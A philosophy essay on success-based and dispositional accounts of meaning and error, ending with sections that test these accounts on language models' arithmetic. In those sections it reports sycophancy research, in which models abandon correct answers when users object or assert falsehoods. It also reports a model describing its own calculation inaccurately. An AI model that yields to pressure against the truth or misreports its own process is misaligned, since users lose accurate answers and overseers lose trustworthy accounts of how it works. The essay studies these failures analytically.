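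Nanay's theory gives sensible results for the hiker's movements. If she grasps the flask where it is, her representation of its position is correct, even if a hole in the flask then keeps her from drinking. If she expects a full flask and her arm flies up because it is empty, she has misrepresented its weight. But her belief that the flask contains water isn't a pragmatic representation, since she would make the same movements if it contained vodka of the same weight. Nanay accepts a similar consequence about a woman who slaps Cary Grant. Her pragmatic representation would be the same if she thought of him as Archibald Leach, because it concerns where his face is, not who he is. Nanay offers his theory as a starting point and leaves the content of beliefs to be explained in some other way.

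González de Prado Salas argues that the account doesn't pick out the right content even for these simple states. When a frog snaps its tongue at the spot where it represents a fly, it is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is at that spot. But it is also more likely to catch the fly if the fly is in the same hemisphere as the frog, since otherwise it has no chance. He adds that the frog's chances are better if the fly is slightly to the right of the spot than if it isn't, because the tongue may land off target and a fly that isn't slightly to the right could be anywhere in the universe.

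The last example is less convincing than the others, because a frog with good eyesight doesn't snap at random. In 100 snaps at one spot, the fly might be at the spot 90 times, slightly to the right 5 times and somewhere else 5 times. If the frog catches 72 of the 90 flies at the spot, one of the 5 to the right and none of the rest, it succeeds 20 per cent of the time when the fly is to the right and about 76 per cent of the time when it isn't. So the fly's being to the right lowers the frog's chance of success.

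The hemisphere example still needs an answer. Nanay could say that the content is the condition that raises the probability of success the most, but the frog is even more likely to succeed if the fly is at the spot and there is no gust of wind. The frog would then also represent the absence of wind, falling leaves and every other obstacle.

Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, tries to extend Nanay's idea to beliefs by combining it with Whyte's. He begins with the content of a whole set of beliefs and holds that their accuracy raises the probability of success, whether or not the agent's other representations are accurate. The hiker's beliefs could then be true even though her attempt to drink fails. But the absence of a hole would also raise the probability of success, so we would still need a reason to leave it out of what she believes.

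### Whether content can still explain success

If someone asks how the hiker quenched her thirst, we may answer that she had a true belief about where to find water. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1996 that theories like Ramsey's, Millikan's and Blackburn's can't make sense of this answer, because they link content too closely to success. On Whyte's principle, saying that her belief was true means that the conditions that guarantee the success of her actions held. Explaining her success by the truth of her belief would then mean saying that she succeeded because the conditions for her success held.

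Fisher replies in *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* that we can give good explanations of success by attributing content, and that we need a theory linking content to success to do so.

The flask gives some support to Fisher's side. The water in it explains a good deal of her success, even if the truth of her belief may explain little, and the water would have been there even if she had never acted on that belief. If we identify her belief as one about water, we can see which fact her success depended on. We can also predict that she will be able to put out the campfire, and that she will fail both to drink and to put out the fire if someone has secretly emptied the flask. Godfrey-Smith's objection is harder to answer when we ask why her actions succeed in general. If her beliefs are made true or false only by how her actions turn out, we can't explain her overall record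 by saying that most of her beliefs are true.

Causal theories of content may have no advantage here. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* argues that the causal connections that are supposed to give representations their content are irrelevant to explaining practical success. Whether the hiker quenches her thirst depends on whether there is water in the flask when she drinks, not on the causal connection that made her thought about water.

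## Lucky success and misplaced blame

Correction and success each seem to make up for a weakness in the other. The speaker whose adding and subtracting errors match would never correct 115 on paper, but he might do so after running out of tiles. The hiker whose flask leaks fails to get a drink even though she was right that it contained water, and she would stand by that belief, since the water is all over her sleeve. This suggests a test that requires both failure and correction:

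Applying a concept C to a thing x is an error if and only if, were the thinker to act on the application, (a) the action would fail and (b) the thinker would withdraw the application.

We can call this the counterfactual error condition. It covers applications that nobody ever acts on. If the hiker thinks her empty flask is full but leaves it in her rucksack all day, she is still wrong, because if she had tried to drink from it she would have got nothing and changed her mind.

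The condition is a reconstruction, and it would be unfair to hold either Blackburn or Coates to it. Coates opens his 1986 note in *Mind* with the simple dispositional account that Kripke attacks, which doesn't mention success or failure. By 1997, he was relying on extended dispositions to fix a word's extension and also appealing to practical breakdowns. He therefore had both parts of the condition, but claiming that failure and withdrawal together make an application wrong is a further step.

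### The traveller's watch

A traveller believes that the four o'clock train to London leaves at five. His watch is an hour fast, so he walks onto the platform at four, when it shows five, and catches the train. González de Prado Salas gives this as an example of fortuitous success, in which an action succeeds despite a false belief. The traveller is wrong about when the train leaves, but his action doesn't fail, so the condition implies that he has made no mistake.

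His two errors cancel out. Let *a* be the number of hours by which he puts the departure too late, and *b* the number of hours by which his watch is fast. He reaches the platform at this time:

> 4 o'clock + a − b

He arrives just as the train is leaving whenever a = b. His success is therefore consistent with a = b = 1, but equally consistent with a = b = 0, where he would be right about both the train and the time.

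Whyte replies that a false belief may lead to success on one occasion, but not in every action it might cause. Dokic and Engel also derive truth conditions from possible actions, and they think this answers the familiar objection to pragmatism that some useful beliefs are false. The reply works well for the traveller, because comparing other actions he might take reveals both of his false beliefs. If he told a friend with an accurate watch that the train left at five, she would miss it, because her arrival depends only on *a*. If he went to a seven o'clock concert, he would get there at six and find the doors locked, because his arrival depends only on *b*.

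However, we can't just change the condition so that one failure among all the possible actions makes a belief an error. True beliefs also lead to failure when something unexpected gets in the way, so every belief would then count as an error. Instead, we have to work out the contents of the traveller's beliefs together, as we did with the hiker's. The traveller has enough other dealings with clocks and trains to make this possible.

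Blackburn replies that truth is necessary only for non-accidental success. This again raises the question of how to recognise an accident without already knowing that the belief is false.

Appealing to the rarity of lucky success doesn't solve the problem, because such success can be frequent. If the traveller makes the same trip every weekday for a year and never resets his watch, he will catch the train about 250 times and still be just as wrong about it on the last day.

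We could instead say that a success is accidental if it depends on a coincidence between unrelated things, such as his misreading of the timetable and the fault in his watch. But people with true beliefs also depend on unrelated things. A traveller who catches the train in the ordinary way relies on a timetable and a watch that were made independently. And success with a false belief needn't involve a coincidence. Suppose the traveller's wife knows he thinks the train leaves at five, and puts his watch forward every morning so that he will catch it. He then doesn't arrive on time by accident, but he is still wrong about the train. Blackburn could say that the success is accidental from the traveller's point of view because it doesn't come about in the way he expects, but we can't say what he expects without knowing what he believes.

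Dokic and Engel have a stricter notion of intentional action that might help, on which an action is intentional only if the beliefs behind it amount to knowledge, or are at least well grounded. The traveller doesn't know that the train leaves at five, so we could disregard his success, even in the version with the helpful wife. But knowledge requires truth, so we would have to know what he believes, and whether it is true, before we could decide whether his success counts. If good grounds are enough, the problem returns, because a misprinted timetable can give someone good grounds for a false belief. Their notion therefore can't define "accidental" for someone who wants to derive content from success.

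Blackburn's better answer is that his theory applies to terms rather than whole beliefs. The traveller has used "five o'clock" for years to get to shops, meetings and concerts, usually with a watch that kept good time, and he succeeded partly because of facts about five o'clock. His term for the train likewise refers to the train. Combining the two terms gives the false belief that the train leaves at five. We don't have to decide whether this success was an accident, as long as most of his other successes with the same terms were not.

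### Ninety chanterelles and ten look-alikes

A forager brings home 100 mushrooms and calls them all "chanterelles". Ninety of them are chanterelles. The other ten belong to a different species that looks and tastes the same to her and is just as safe to eat. She cooks each mushroom in a separate meal and enjoys every one. Because none of her meals fails and she never takes back the word, the counterfactual error condition counts none of her uses of the word as errors, although ten of them are.

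This is harder to deal with than the traveller's luck. The look-alikes make good meals because they are good to eat, and the next ten will be just as good. The forager can also dry her mushrooms or give them to the neighbours, and the look-alikes will serve her equally well, whereas the traveller would have gone wrong if he had used his belief for something else. Looking at terms instead of beliefs doesn't help either. Her meals succeeded because the mushrooms were safe and tasty, which is true of all 100. Their species doesn't explain the success of even the 90 meals made with real chanterelles. On Blackburn's proposal, then, her word seems to refer to tasty mushrooms of a certain appearance.

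Some false beliefs are regularly useful without causing this difficulty. Dokic and Engel mention David Papineau's example of people who fight more effectively because they falsely believe they won't be injured. If a soldier with this belief charges, wins and comes back with a broken arm, he withdraws the belief. But his charge succeeded, so the belief again doesn't count as an error under the counterfactual error condition. Papineau distinguishes the primary purpose of beliefs, which is to satisfy desires when the beliefs are true, from secondary purposes such as giving people courage. We can tell what the soldier's belief is about from other things it might lead him to do, such as leaving his shield behind. Nothing the forager does with her mushrooms provides similar evidence of content.

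A defender of the condition might deny that the forager has made any errors, perhaps because "chanterelle" is one of those words for which Coates rules out systematic mistakes, and she uses it for any mushroom with that look and taste. That would be true of a woman who had made up the word for use in her own kitchen. But suppose the forager learned it from a field guide and believes that chanterelles are a single species with several look-alikes. If the guide's author told her that ten mushrooms in her basket were look-alikes, we would expect her to say that she had got them wrong. The two women could cook the same meals with the same success, so that success doesn't determine what either of them means.

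The soldier and forager cases both suggest that we should drop clause (a). Castellano (2018), in *Concepts*, proposes an account of error that relies on correction alone. He describes toddlers who sort coloured objects into boxes. Before they can name the colours properly, they start to take a green object back out of the red box. On his account, someone who has the concept red is disposed to pick out red things, and also to correct herself when she has mistaken something blue for something red. When she looks more carefully, she treats the object as she has regularly treated blue things. Castellano uses this to answer the objection that she might be following a disjunctive rule, such as "red, or blue in misleading conditions". Under that rule, she would have no reason to correct herself.

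Suppose the forager has a second basket for look-alikes and would move the ten mushrooms to it if she examined them carefully at home. If error requires only that she would correct herself, she has made ten errors, even though none of these mushrooms would have hurt her. Also requiring a failed action therefore only made the condition worse. But Castellano's account requires a thinker with the concept red to have related concepts such as blue, and the forager in the original case has never sorted the look-alikes separately. If she examined them more carefully, she would probably become more confident that they were chanterelles.

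### Blaming the milk

Now suppose that all ten look-alikes make the forager ill. She still eats each mushroom in a separate meal, always with a glass of milk. Six times she blames the mushroom and decides it wasn't a chanterelle. The other four times she blames the milk and still judges that the mushroom was a chanterelle. Three more times, she eats a real chanterelle with milk that has gone off. The milk makes her ill, but she blames the mushroom and withdraws her true judgement that it was a chanterelle.

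| What she eats | Number of meals | Is she ill? | Does she withdraw "chanterelle"? | Verdict of the condition | Was she wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike, and she blames the mushroom | 6 | Yes | Yes | Error | Yes |
| Look-alike, and she blames the milk | 4 | Yes | No | No error | Yes |
| Chanterelle with bad milk, and she blames the mushroom | 3 | Yes | Yes | Error | No |
| Chanterelle with good milk | 87 | No | No | No error | No |

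The condition counts nine errors, close to the true number of ten. But it misses four real errors and adds three that she didn't make, so seven of its verdicts are wrong. If she had wrongly blamed one more good chanterelle, it would have counted the correct total of ten errors but got eight verdicts wrong. A theory of content has to identify which applications are errors, not just how many there are.

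If these verdicts fixed the extension of her word, it would apply to 91 of the mushrooms: the 87 chanterelles she ate with good milk and the four look-alikes she excused. It would not apply to a chanterelle she ate with bad milk. Her decision about what to blame also depends on her other beliefs, such as how long she thinks milk keeps in hot weather, so clause (b) is open to Boghossian's argument from background beliefs.

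Clause (b) causes most of the wrong verdicts in this example. If every failed meal counted as an error, whatever she thought about it, there would be 13 errors and only three verdicts would be wrong. We could improve on this by asking what would happen if she ate each mushroom without milk. The ten look-alikes would still make her ill and the three chanterelles wouldn't, so we would find exactly the ten errors without relying on her diagnosis.

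But this comparison only separates harmful mushrooms from harmless ones. It gives the right answer because every look-alike in her basket happens to be harmful and every chanterelle safe. If only five of the ten look-alikes were harmful, the comparison would find only five errors.

### What she wanted from the meal

So far we have assumed that we know which actions failed. But an action fails only if it doesn't give the agent what she wants, and someone interpreting her behaviour has to work out what that is. In the earlier example of the ten harmless look-alikes, all ten meals succeeded if the forager wanted a good supper, but all ten failed, though nobody noticed, if she wanted to eat chanterelles. The interpreter can therefore count either no failures or ten, depending on which desire he attributes to her, even though what she did, ate and felt is the same in both cases.

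Ascribing a desire to eat chanterelles gives the result we were looking for. But an interpreter can ascribe that desire to the forager only if the forager has a concept that applies to chanterelles and not to the look-alikes, which is what we were trying to establish. Dokic and Engel wouldn't expect us to determine what she desires before we determine what she believes. Whyte's account of basic desires would let us do that, but on his account all ten meals were successes, because they left her keen to gather more of the same.

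Withdrawal also needs interpretation. Suppose that after an illness the forager stops picking mushrooms with a certain kind of stem. She may have decided that they aren't chanterelles, or that they are a kind of chanterelle that makes her ill. In the first case, she has withdrawn the application, and in the second she has kept it and given up her belief that all chanterelles are safe. Either way, she leaves the same mushrooms unpicked. We could ask her, but we would then have to interpret her answer, which would probably include "chanterelle", the word whose content is in question.

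An interpreter can also miss an error by ascribing a belief the agent doesn't have. Someone who sees the traveller board the train at four o'clock will naturally assume that he knew when it left and what time it was. The principle of charity, on which we should interpret people as right about most things, supports the same conclusion. The interpreter then credits the traveller with two true beliefs in place of his two false ones. The interpreter will probably discover this mistake by following him to the concert, but won't discover the harmless look-alikes by following the forager around her kitchen for longer.

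### Giving her more information

The forager wouldn't have blamed the wrong thing if she had known which milk was bad. We could therefore say that an application is an error if she would withdraw it after learning all the relevant facts. This version doesn't require anyone to fall ill, so it might cover the harmless look-alikes too. *The Reliability of Case Judgments* proposes a similar theory of reference, in which a term refers to a kind if and only if its users would probably apply it, under ideal conditions, to all and only the things of that kind.

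It is hard to say which facts the forager should learn. If we tell her that these ten mushrooms aren't chanterelles, she will certainly stop calling them chanterelles, but we have used the concept of a chanterelle to state the fact. We could try to avoid the concept by telling her only that the ten differ from the other 90 in their spores and DNA. She might then conclude that they aren't chanterelles, or that there are two species of chanterelle. Which conclusion is correct depends on what she meant by the word, and she can't learn that from the spores or DNA.

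Båve presents the familiar trouble with ideal conditions as a dilemma. A list of everything that could interfere with a speaker may never end, but using the phrase "in ideal circumstances" instead may make the account false or trivial. He thinks, though, that philosophers have exaggerated how many and how varied the exceptions are, and he notes that others defend such general qualifications by pointing to their role in science. These replies may well help with the traveller and the milk, where a short list of conditions, including an accurate watch and fresh milk, would rule out the mistakes. They don't help with the harmless look-alikes, because nothing interferes with the forager when she picks one. She is sober and rested, the light is good, and the mushroom looks exactly like a chanterelle.

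In a footnote, Båve suggests that having the concept HORSE may consist in being disposed to apply it in response to a certain range of similar perceptions, rather than in being disposed to apply it to all and only horses. This would also explain how the forager can have a concept at all despite making so many mistakes. But chanterelles and look-alikes produce the same perceptions in her, so her response to those perceptions doesn't explain why the concept covers only chanterelles.

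Even if we could describe the information neutrally, giving it to her might change what she means. The original condition has a similar defect. Suppose the forager sees a farm dog and thinks it is asleep. If she acted on this belief by tiptoeing past, the gravel would crunch, the dog would wake up and bark, and she would decide that it had been awake all along. Her action would fail and she would withdraw "asleep", so the condition counts her belief as an error, even though the dog is asleep and will stay asleep if she keeps away.

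Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy. It is the mistake of explaining how things are by how they would be in some other situation, when bringing about that situation would change what we wanted to explain. In the dog's case, the animal changes. Telling the forager about spores may change her concept. Until now she has gone by look and taste. If she starts to go by spores and removes the ten mushrooms from her basket, she may have discovered ten mistakes or begun to use "chanterelle" more strictly, and her removing them doesn't show which.

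Coates could try to distinguish correction from change by appealing to the speaker's second-order disposition to use the word consistently, but Toribio's objection applies here too. Removing the ten breaks her pattern of use if that pattern is to call every mushroom with a certain look a chanterelle, but restores it if the pattern is to apply the word to one species.

Another way to avoid the fallacy is to ask the informed forager whether she was wrong to call the ten mushrooms chanterelles, rather than whether she would still call them that. This is a better question because it allows for a change in how she uses the word. To answer it, though, she has to work out what she used to mean. If she can get that right or wrong, something other than her answer determines what she meant, and the theory still lacks an account of what that is. If any answer she gives is automatically correct, what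 she meant last year could depend on her mood today, and she could never be mistaken about it.

### Finding more things to do with a mushroom

Considering all possible actions helped with the traveller, so we could look for something the forager might do that would work with a chanterelle but not with a look-alike. Suppose chanterelles turn a certain liquid blue and the look-alikes don't. She believes that chanterelles turn it blue, drops in one of the ten, and the liquid stays clear. This is the first of her actions to fail because of the mushroom's species.

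But she had two beliefs about chanterelles, and the failure doesn't tell us which of them was false:

| If "chanterelle" applies to | "This is a chanterelle" | "Chanterelles turn the liquid blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Chanterelles only | False | True |
| Chanterelles and look-alikes | True | False |

On either interpretation, exactly one of her beliefs is false, so her failure fits both. We can blame the failure on "this is a chanterelle" only if we assume that the word doesn't apply to the look-alike.

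Further tests might make the broader interpretation less plausible. If the forager had 50 beliefs about how chanterelles grow, smell and react to chemicals, all true of chanterelles but false of the look-alikes, it would be odd to insist on an interpretation that made all 50 false. A mycologist might have beliefs like these, but the forager only has beliefs about cooking, and those are true of both species.

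The forager may also never have heard of the liquid. If so, González de Prado Salas's objection to adding actions that an agent isn't disposed to perform applies. To add the test with the liquid, we have to give her a new belief about chanterelles. This risks the conditional fallacy, because once she has learned to test for chanterelles with the liquid, she may no longer mean by the word what she meant when she only cooked them.

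### Asking an expert

Finally, we could say that an application is an error if an expert would reject it and the thinker would accept the correction. A mycologist would remove the ten look-alikes whether or not they were harmful. He would also tell the forager that the three mushrooms she blamed for the bad milk were chanterelles. If she accepts both corrections, all 100 verdicts are right, which is the best result so far.

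This proposal is also less exposed to the conditional fallacy, because the forager is willing to defer before she meets the mycologist. That willingness distinguishes her from the woman who made up the word for her own kitchen, who would tell him that she calls both kinds chanterelles. But someone can accept an expert's advice without accepting a correction. A cook who had always used the word for both species might adopt the mycologist's usage to avoid confusion at the market, without thinking she had ever been wrong. For the proposal to work, the forager must think she had misapplied the word as she already meant it.

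We also have to choose the expert. If we choose someone who can tell chanterelles from other mushrooms, we have assumed that the forager's word is about chanterelles. An expert on tasty yellow mushrooms, such as a chef, would put all 100 back in the basket. We could avoid this assumption by choosing whoever she would in fact defer to, but that could be a confident neighbour who makes the same mistakes.

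Even with the right expert, we would need an account of what he means by "chanterelle", just as we did for the teacher's "+". Suppose the ten mushrooms belong to a species that no mycologist has yet distinguished from chanterelles. The expert would approve all 100, and the test would show no errors. If his colleagues later discovered the difference, they would have to decide, with no better-informed expert to ask, whether they had been wrong about mushrooms like these or had used the word for both species and were now narrowing its meaning.

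## A language model that adds and is asked to check

The mycologist could find the forager's mistakes because she was willing to accept his corrections. Language models also change their answers when somebody objects, sometimes when the objection is wrong, so they are a good test of how much we can learn about content from corrections. A current chatbot asked for 57 + 68 will almost certainly answer 125. Does it mean addition by "+"?

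A language model is a program that continues a text. Schüle (2024) describes the steps in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. The program divides the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. A neural network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampling procedure picks one according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the network by adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts the next token well in a huge collection of writing, and they usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers.

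The model's disposition is therefore a probability distribution over answers. Suppose a small model, given "57 + 68 =", assigns a probability of 0.9 to 125 and 0.1 to 115. In 100 separate conversations, it will answer 125 about 90 times and 115, which leaves out the carry, about ten times. On Warren's account, a disposition is stable only if the proportion of unusual answers approaches zero as attempts increase. Here it settles at a tenth, so the model has no stable disposition for this sum. But if the operator sets the sampler to always pick the most probable token, all 100 answers will be 125. The weights are the same in both cases, and it would be strange if a setting outside the network decided whether the network meant anything.

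Blackburn's account looks more promising because it is based on which answer the model would stand by after investigation. If the model would replace 115 after checking, then 115 was a slip.

### Adding by turning dials

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three small models with publicly available weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98 per cent.

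Inside each network, the activity for a number follows a pattern that we can picture as a set of dials and a ruler. One dial turns once every 10 numbers, so its hand shows the last digit. Others turn once every 2, 5 and 100 numbers, and the ruler shows roughly how large the number is. The network appears to add by turning the dials. For 57 + 68, the hand on the 10-number dial starts at 7, moves forward by 8 and stops at 5. The hand on the 100-number dial moves from 57 round to 25. The reading on the ruler is somewhere near 125, and only 125 fits all these readings.

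To test this, they ran a model on one sum and copied its dials and ruler for the first number into a run on a different sum. The answer shifted towards that of the original sum, by up to 86 per cent as much as when they copied the network's whole state for that number. They couldn't isolate the step that turns the dials, and they say the models may combine this method with others.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B also uses dials like these for months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer, do the adding in all these tasks. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the network's state from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14.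 Even for questions where the model named the wrong month, such as twenty months after October, the copied state produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions.

Copying the state for 14 also made the answer 114 more likely. The dials found in the model repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. All of these divide 100, so every hand points the same way for 14 and 114. The dials alone therefore fit addition and "addition, give or take a hundred" equally well, which makes this a real example of a bent rule, not one a philosopher invented. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this circuit as several parallel computations that are each ambiguous but together point to one answer. That seems right for small sums, where the ruler distinguishes 14 from 114, but it doesn't follow that the parts settle the answer for numbers of every size.

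Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 to get 95 by two routes at once. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other determines that the last digit is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model also uses the second route in text that isn't about arithmetic, for example to complete the year in a journal reference from the volume number and the year before the journal began. Replacing the internal pattern for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changes the year it predicts from 1995 to 1998. But when a user asks how it got 95, the model replies that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

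That is the method taught in schools, and it doesn't describe what happened in the network. Blackburn already grants that speakers' explanations can't settle which rule they follow, so the mismatch is less serious for him than for an account that relied on those explanations. But it does cause trouble for his second clause, which extends the procedures a speaker is disposed to use, because the model has at least two. It can give 95 straight away by combining an estimate with a last digit, or it can write out the columns and carry the 1. The two procedures may give different answers for longer sums, as the column method and the bricks did for the speaker with matching errors.

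### Digits that miss the carry

Some small models make the mistake we have been discussing. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 addition problems, each with three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for carries from columns it hasn't reached yet. It got 86 per cent of the digits right, but only 28 per cent of the complete sums. In the column they studied most closely, 93 per cent of the wrong digits were off by one, as if the model had missed a carry or added an extra one. These problems were hard for a small model, and the results don't show the limits of the largest current systems.

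Wen and colleagues explain the errors by supposing that the network represents the carry as a continuous quantity:

> Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. If Φ is 1.5, a little noise in the network doesn't change the carry, but if Φ is 1.02, the same noise can turn a carry of 1 into 0. As this predicts, the model made errors often when Φ was near a whole number and rarely when it was halfway between two. By this formula, 57 + 68 is about as safe as a sum with a carry can be, because 7 + 8 gives 1.5. The sum 57 + 63 is riskier, because 7 + 3 gives exactly 1.

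They also trained small programs called probes to read information from the network's internal state. A probe could recover the correct digit about 95 per cent of the time, and other tests confirmed that useful information often remains when the output is wrong. These results might suggest that the model represented the right sum internally but made an error in writing it out, and therefore that it means addition.

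But another probe recovered the digit the no-carry function would give, the last digit of the column's total before any carry, 98.6 per cent of the time. We can therefore read both functions from the same state, and the first probe finds the digits of the true sum because the researchers trained it to find them. To show that the network adds, we would have to point to how it uses this information. Wen and colleagues found that nudging the state towards a higher carry changed the digit the model produced, which is good evidence that the carry matters to the output. But the finding leaves open whether a missed carry is a mistake in adding or a correct step in some more complicated function, as with the two calculators.

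Blackburn could call the model's missed carries mistakes if the model would correct them. Wen and colleagues also tested whether it would. Whenever a probe disagreed with the model's digit, they inserted the words "That step looks incorrect. Let's re-do just this step" and had the model produce the digit again. This corrected 0.08 per cent of the wrong digits for Qwen3-4B, 8.4 per cent for the larger Qwen3-8B and 17.6 per cent for Gemma-3-4B. A method that compared the column total and the carry inside the network, without prompting the model again, corrected about 30 per cent of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and left 98 per cent of its right ones unchanged.

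These models nearly always repeat their wrong digits after the inserted sentence. If that sentence counts as a request to investigate, Blackburn's first clause implies that the digits were correct. But the models had to produce the digit again immediately, without writing anything down, and few people would do well at checking a ten-digit sum without paper.

### Correcting an answer and giving in

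Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates this from proper correction by sorting changed answers into two kinds:

- In unsupported yielding, the model's answer is right at first, and it abandons the answer after a user objects without giving any new information.
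- In rational updating, the model's answer is wrong at first, and it corrects the answer after receiving relevant evidence.

Training that reduces the yielding can also reduce the updating, so a model that never changes its mind isn't the ideal.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models changed between 4 and 11 per cent of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and between 15 and 34 per cent when the user asserted something false. Depending on the model, between 13 and 27.5 per cent of trials ended with a correct judgement reversed. The figure was 18 per cent for o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

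A model can change its answer for different reasons, which a single rate of change doesn't distinguish. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays with eleven leading models. Each replay contained a question, an answer the model had already committed to, and one scripted line from a user. They compared each replay with an otherwise identical one without that line, so any difference was due to the line. Some lines asserted the opposite answer, and others only challenged the model's answer. The models that yielded most to assertions were often not the ones that yielded most to challenges. On questions with a true answer, one model worked the answer out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any work.

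The findings on empty challenges appear to conflict. In *Not One Belief* (2026), such challenges made models abandon correct answers, but neither challenging models nor repeating the question corrected wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the effect depends on how much the model can write before it commits to a new answer. With room to reason, a model can use an empty challenge as a prompt to correct itself. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) is consistent with this, as it found that written reasoning protected models' correct answers against pressure more than their incorrect ones.

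The way these studies distinguish correction from yielding is a problem for a dispositionalist. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* sorts the cases by whether the first answer was right, which assumes that "+" means addition. Someone testing a chatbot can reasonably assume this, but Blackburn can't, because his account has to establish it.

### What the model stands by

The small model that answers 125 nine times out of ten shows how much depends on the choice of investigation. Suppose that a user's objection makes it change its answer a fifth of the time, which is within the range of rates above. Suppose also that it always gets the sum right when it writes out the columns, and always accepts what a calculator displays. In 100 conversations, we would expect these results:

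| How the model investigates | It ends with 125 | It ends with 115 | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes a second attempt from scratch | 81 | 1 | 18 with two different answers |
| A user says that the answer is 115 | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| A user says that the answer is 5 | 72 | 8 | 20 with the answer 5 |
| It writes out the columns | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| It uses a working calculator | 100 | 0 | 0 |
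| It uses the calculator without a carry wire | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If an objection counts as an investigation, then in some conversations the answer the model stands by is 5, the answer Kripke's sceptic wanted. Counting only the most common final answer would give 125 in every row except the last, but that is because the model usually gets this sum right. If it gave the right answer to a harder sum only 55 times in 100, objections in favour of the wrong answer would leave it with 44 right answers and 56 wrong ones, so under this rule the user's opinion would have changed what the model meant.

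Perhaps we can rule out objections without assuming that 125 is correct. When the model gives in, its final answer matches the user's, whether that is 5 or 115. When it writes out the columns, it reaches 125 regardless of the number the user mentioned or the one it gave first. We could therefore say that a way of investigating has authority only if its result doesn't depend on the answers already proposed. Huang and Zhang's replays are well suited to testing this, because researchers can change the user's line and keep everything else the same.

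This test explains why giving in to a suggestion isn't investigating, and it uses only facts about what the model would do. But it isn't enough to pick out addition. The calculator without a carry wire gives 115 whatever anyone suggests, and so does the column method of the speaker with matching errors, so both pass. A procedure that answered 5 to every question would also pass.

People also give in to pressure. A tired pupil may agree that the answer is 115 because his teacher insists, but nobody would conclude that 115 was right for what he meant, because he hadn't really withdrawn his answer. Something similar may be true of a language model. *Room to Reconsider* reports that several studies found that when a model agrees with a mistaken user, the correct answer often remains in the network's internal states. We might also look at what the model does next. If it agrees that 57 + 68 is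 115 but then orders 125 tiles for the two walls, it hadn't really withdrawn its answer either.

So the model doesn't seem to differ in kind from a person on Blackburn's first clause. For both, we have to decide which procedures have authority, and either may express agreement without revising anything. The model's dispositions are easier to discover because researchers can replay the same conversation thousands of times, whereas they can't return a pupil to the state he was in before he heard an objection. This doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, though, because his argument doesn't depend on a shortage of evidence.

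### Kripke's sceptic and the training text

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the sceptic's question to language models. A model's training text takes the place of the speaker's past sums. It is finite, so it fits quus-like functions as well as addition. They argue that a good score on new examples doesn't show that the model has learned the rule, because those examples are just another finite set of uses.

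They consider the reply that training gives a model dispositions that go beyond the text. They answer that the sceptic can ask what justifies us in expecting new cases to resemble old ones. Blackburn would recognise this as the old problem of induction, which applies equally to the brittle glass. Once training ends, the weights fix the network's probabilities for every text it can take in, including texts that have never occurred. So there is a fact about what the model would answer to 68 + 57, even if nobody is justified in predicting it. This shows that the training text isn't the only relevant fact, though the model's dispositions are finite and include errors, so it doesn't follow that the model means addition.

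Barman and colleagues also ran experiments on ten open models. In one experiment, they spelled out a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked the models to record each step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers but only 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. Barman and colleagues conclude that the models haven't fully learned to apply a rule repeatedly.

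The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about meaning, because people also make more mistakes in longer sums. The 66 correct sums with faulty steps are more interesting, because they suggest that the model often got the answer in some way other than the one it wrote down. Barman and colleagues expect accuracy to decline gradually in a system that has a rule, and they report that models' accuracy tends to collapse suddenly on sums longer than those in their training. A sudden collapse may well be a useful sign of how a model works, but a model that never collapsed would still have passed only finitely many tests, and their own argument would apply to it. They also note that tools might help a model handle longer sums.

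*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a machine can produce all the right sums without following the rule for addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, whom a community continuously holds to its rules, with a model taking a test, which is checked only against a fixed record of past judgements.

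Users correct chatbots every day, and developers use people's judgements to retrain them, so language models get more correction from others than Dummett's islander, who taught himself to solve the Rubik's cube. Experiments on sycophancy suggest that such correction isn't enough, because a model can adapt to the people who correct it without getting better at adding. It seems to matter whether the model treats their objections as a reason to check the numbers again, and the islander could recheck his own work without anyone's help.

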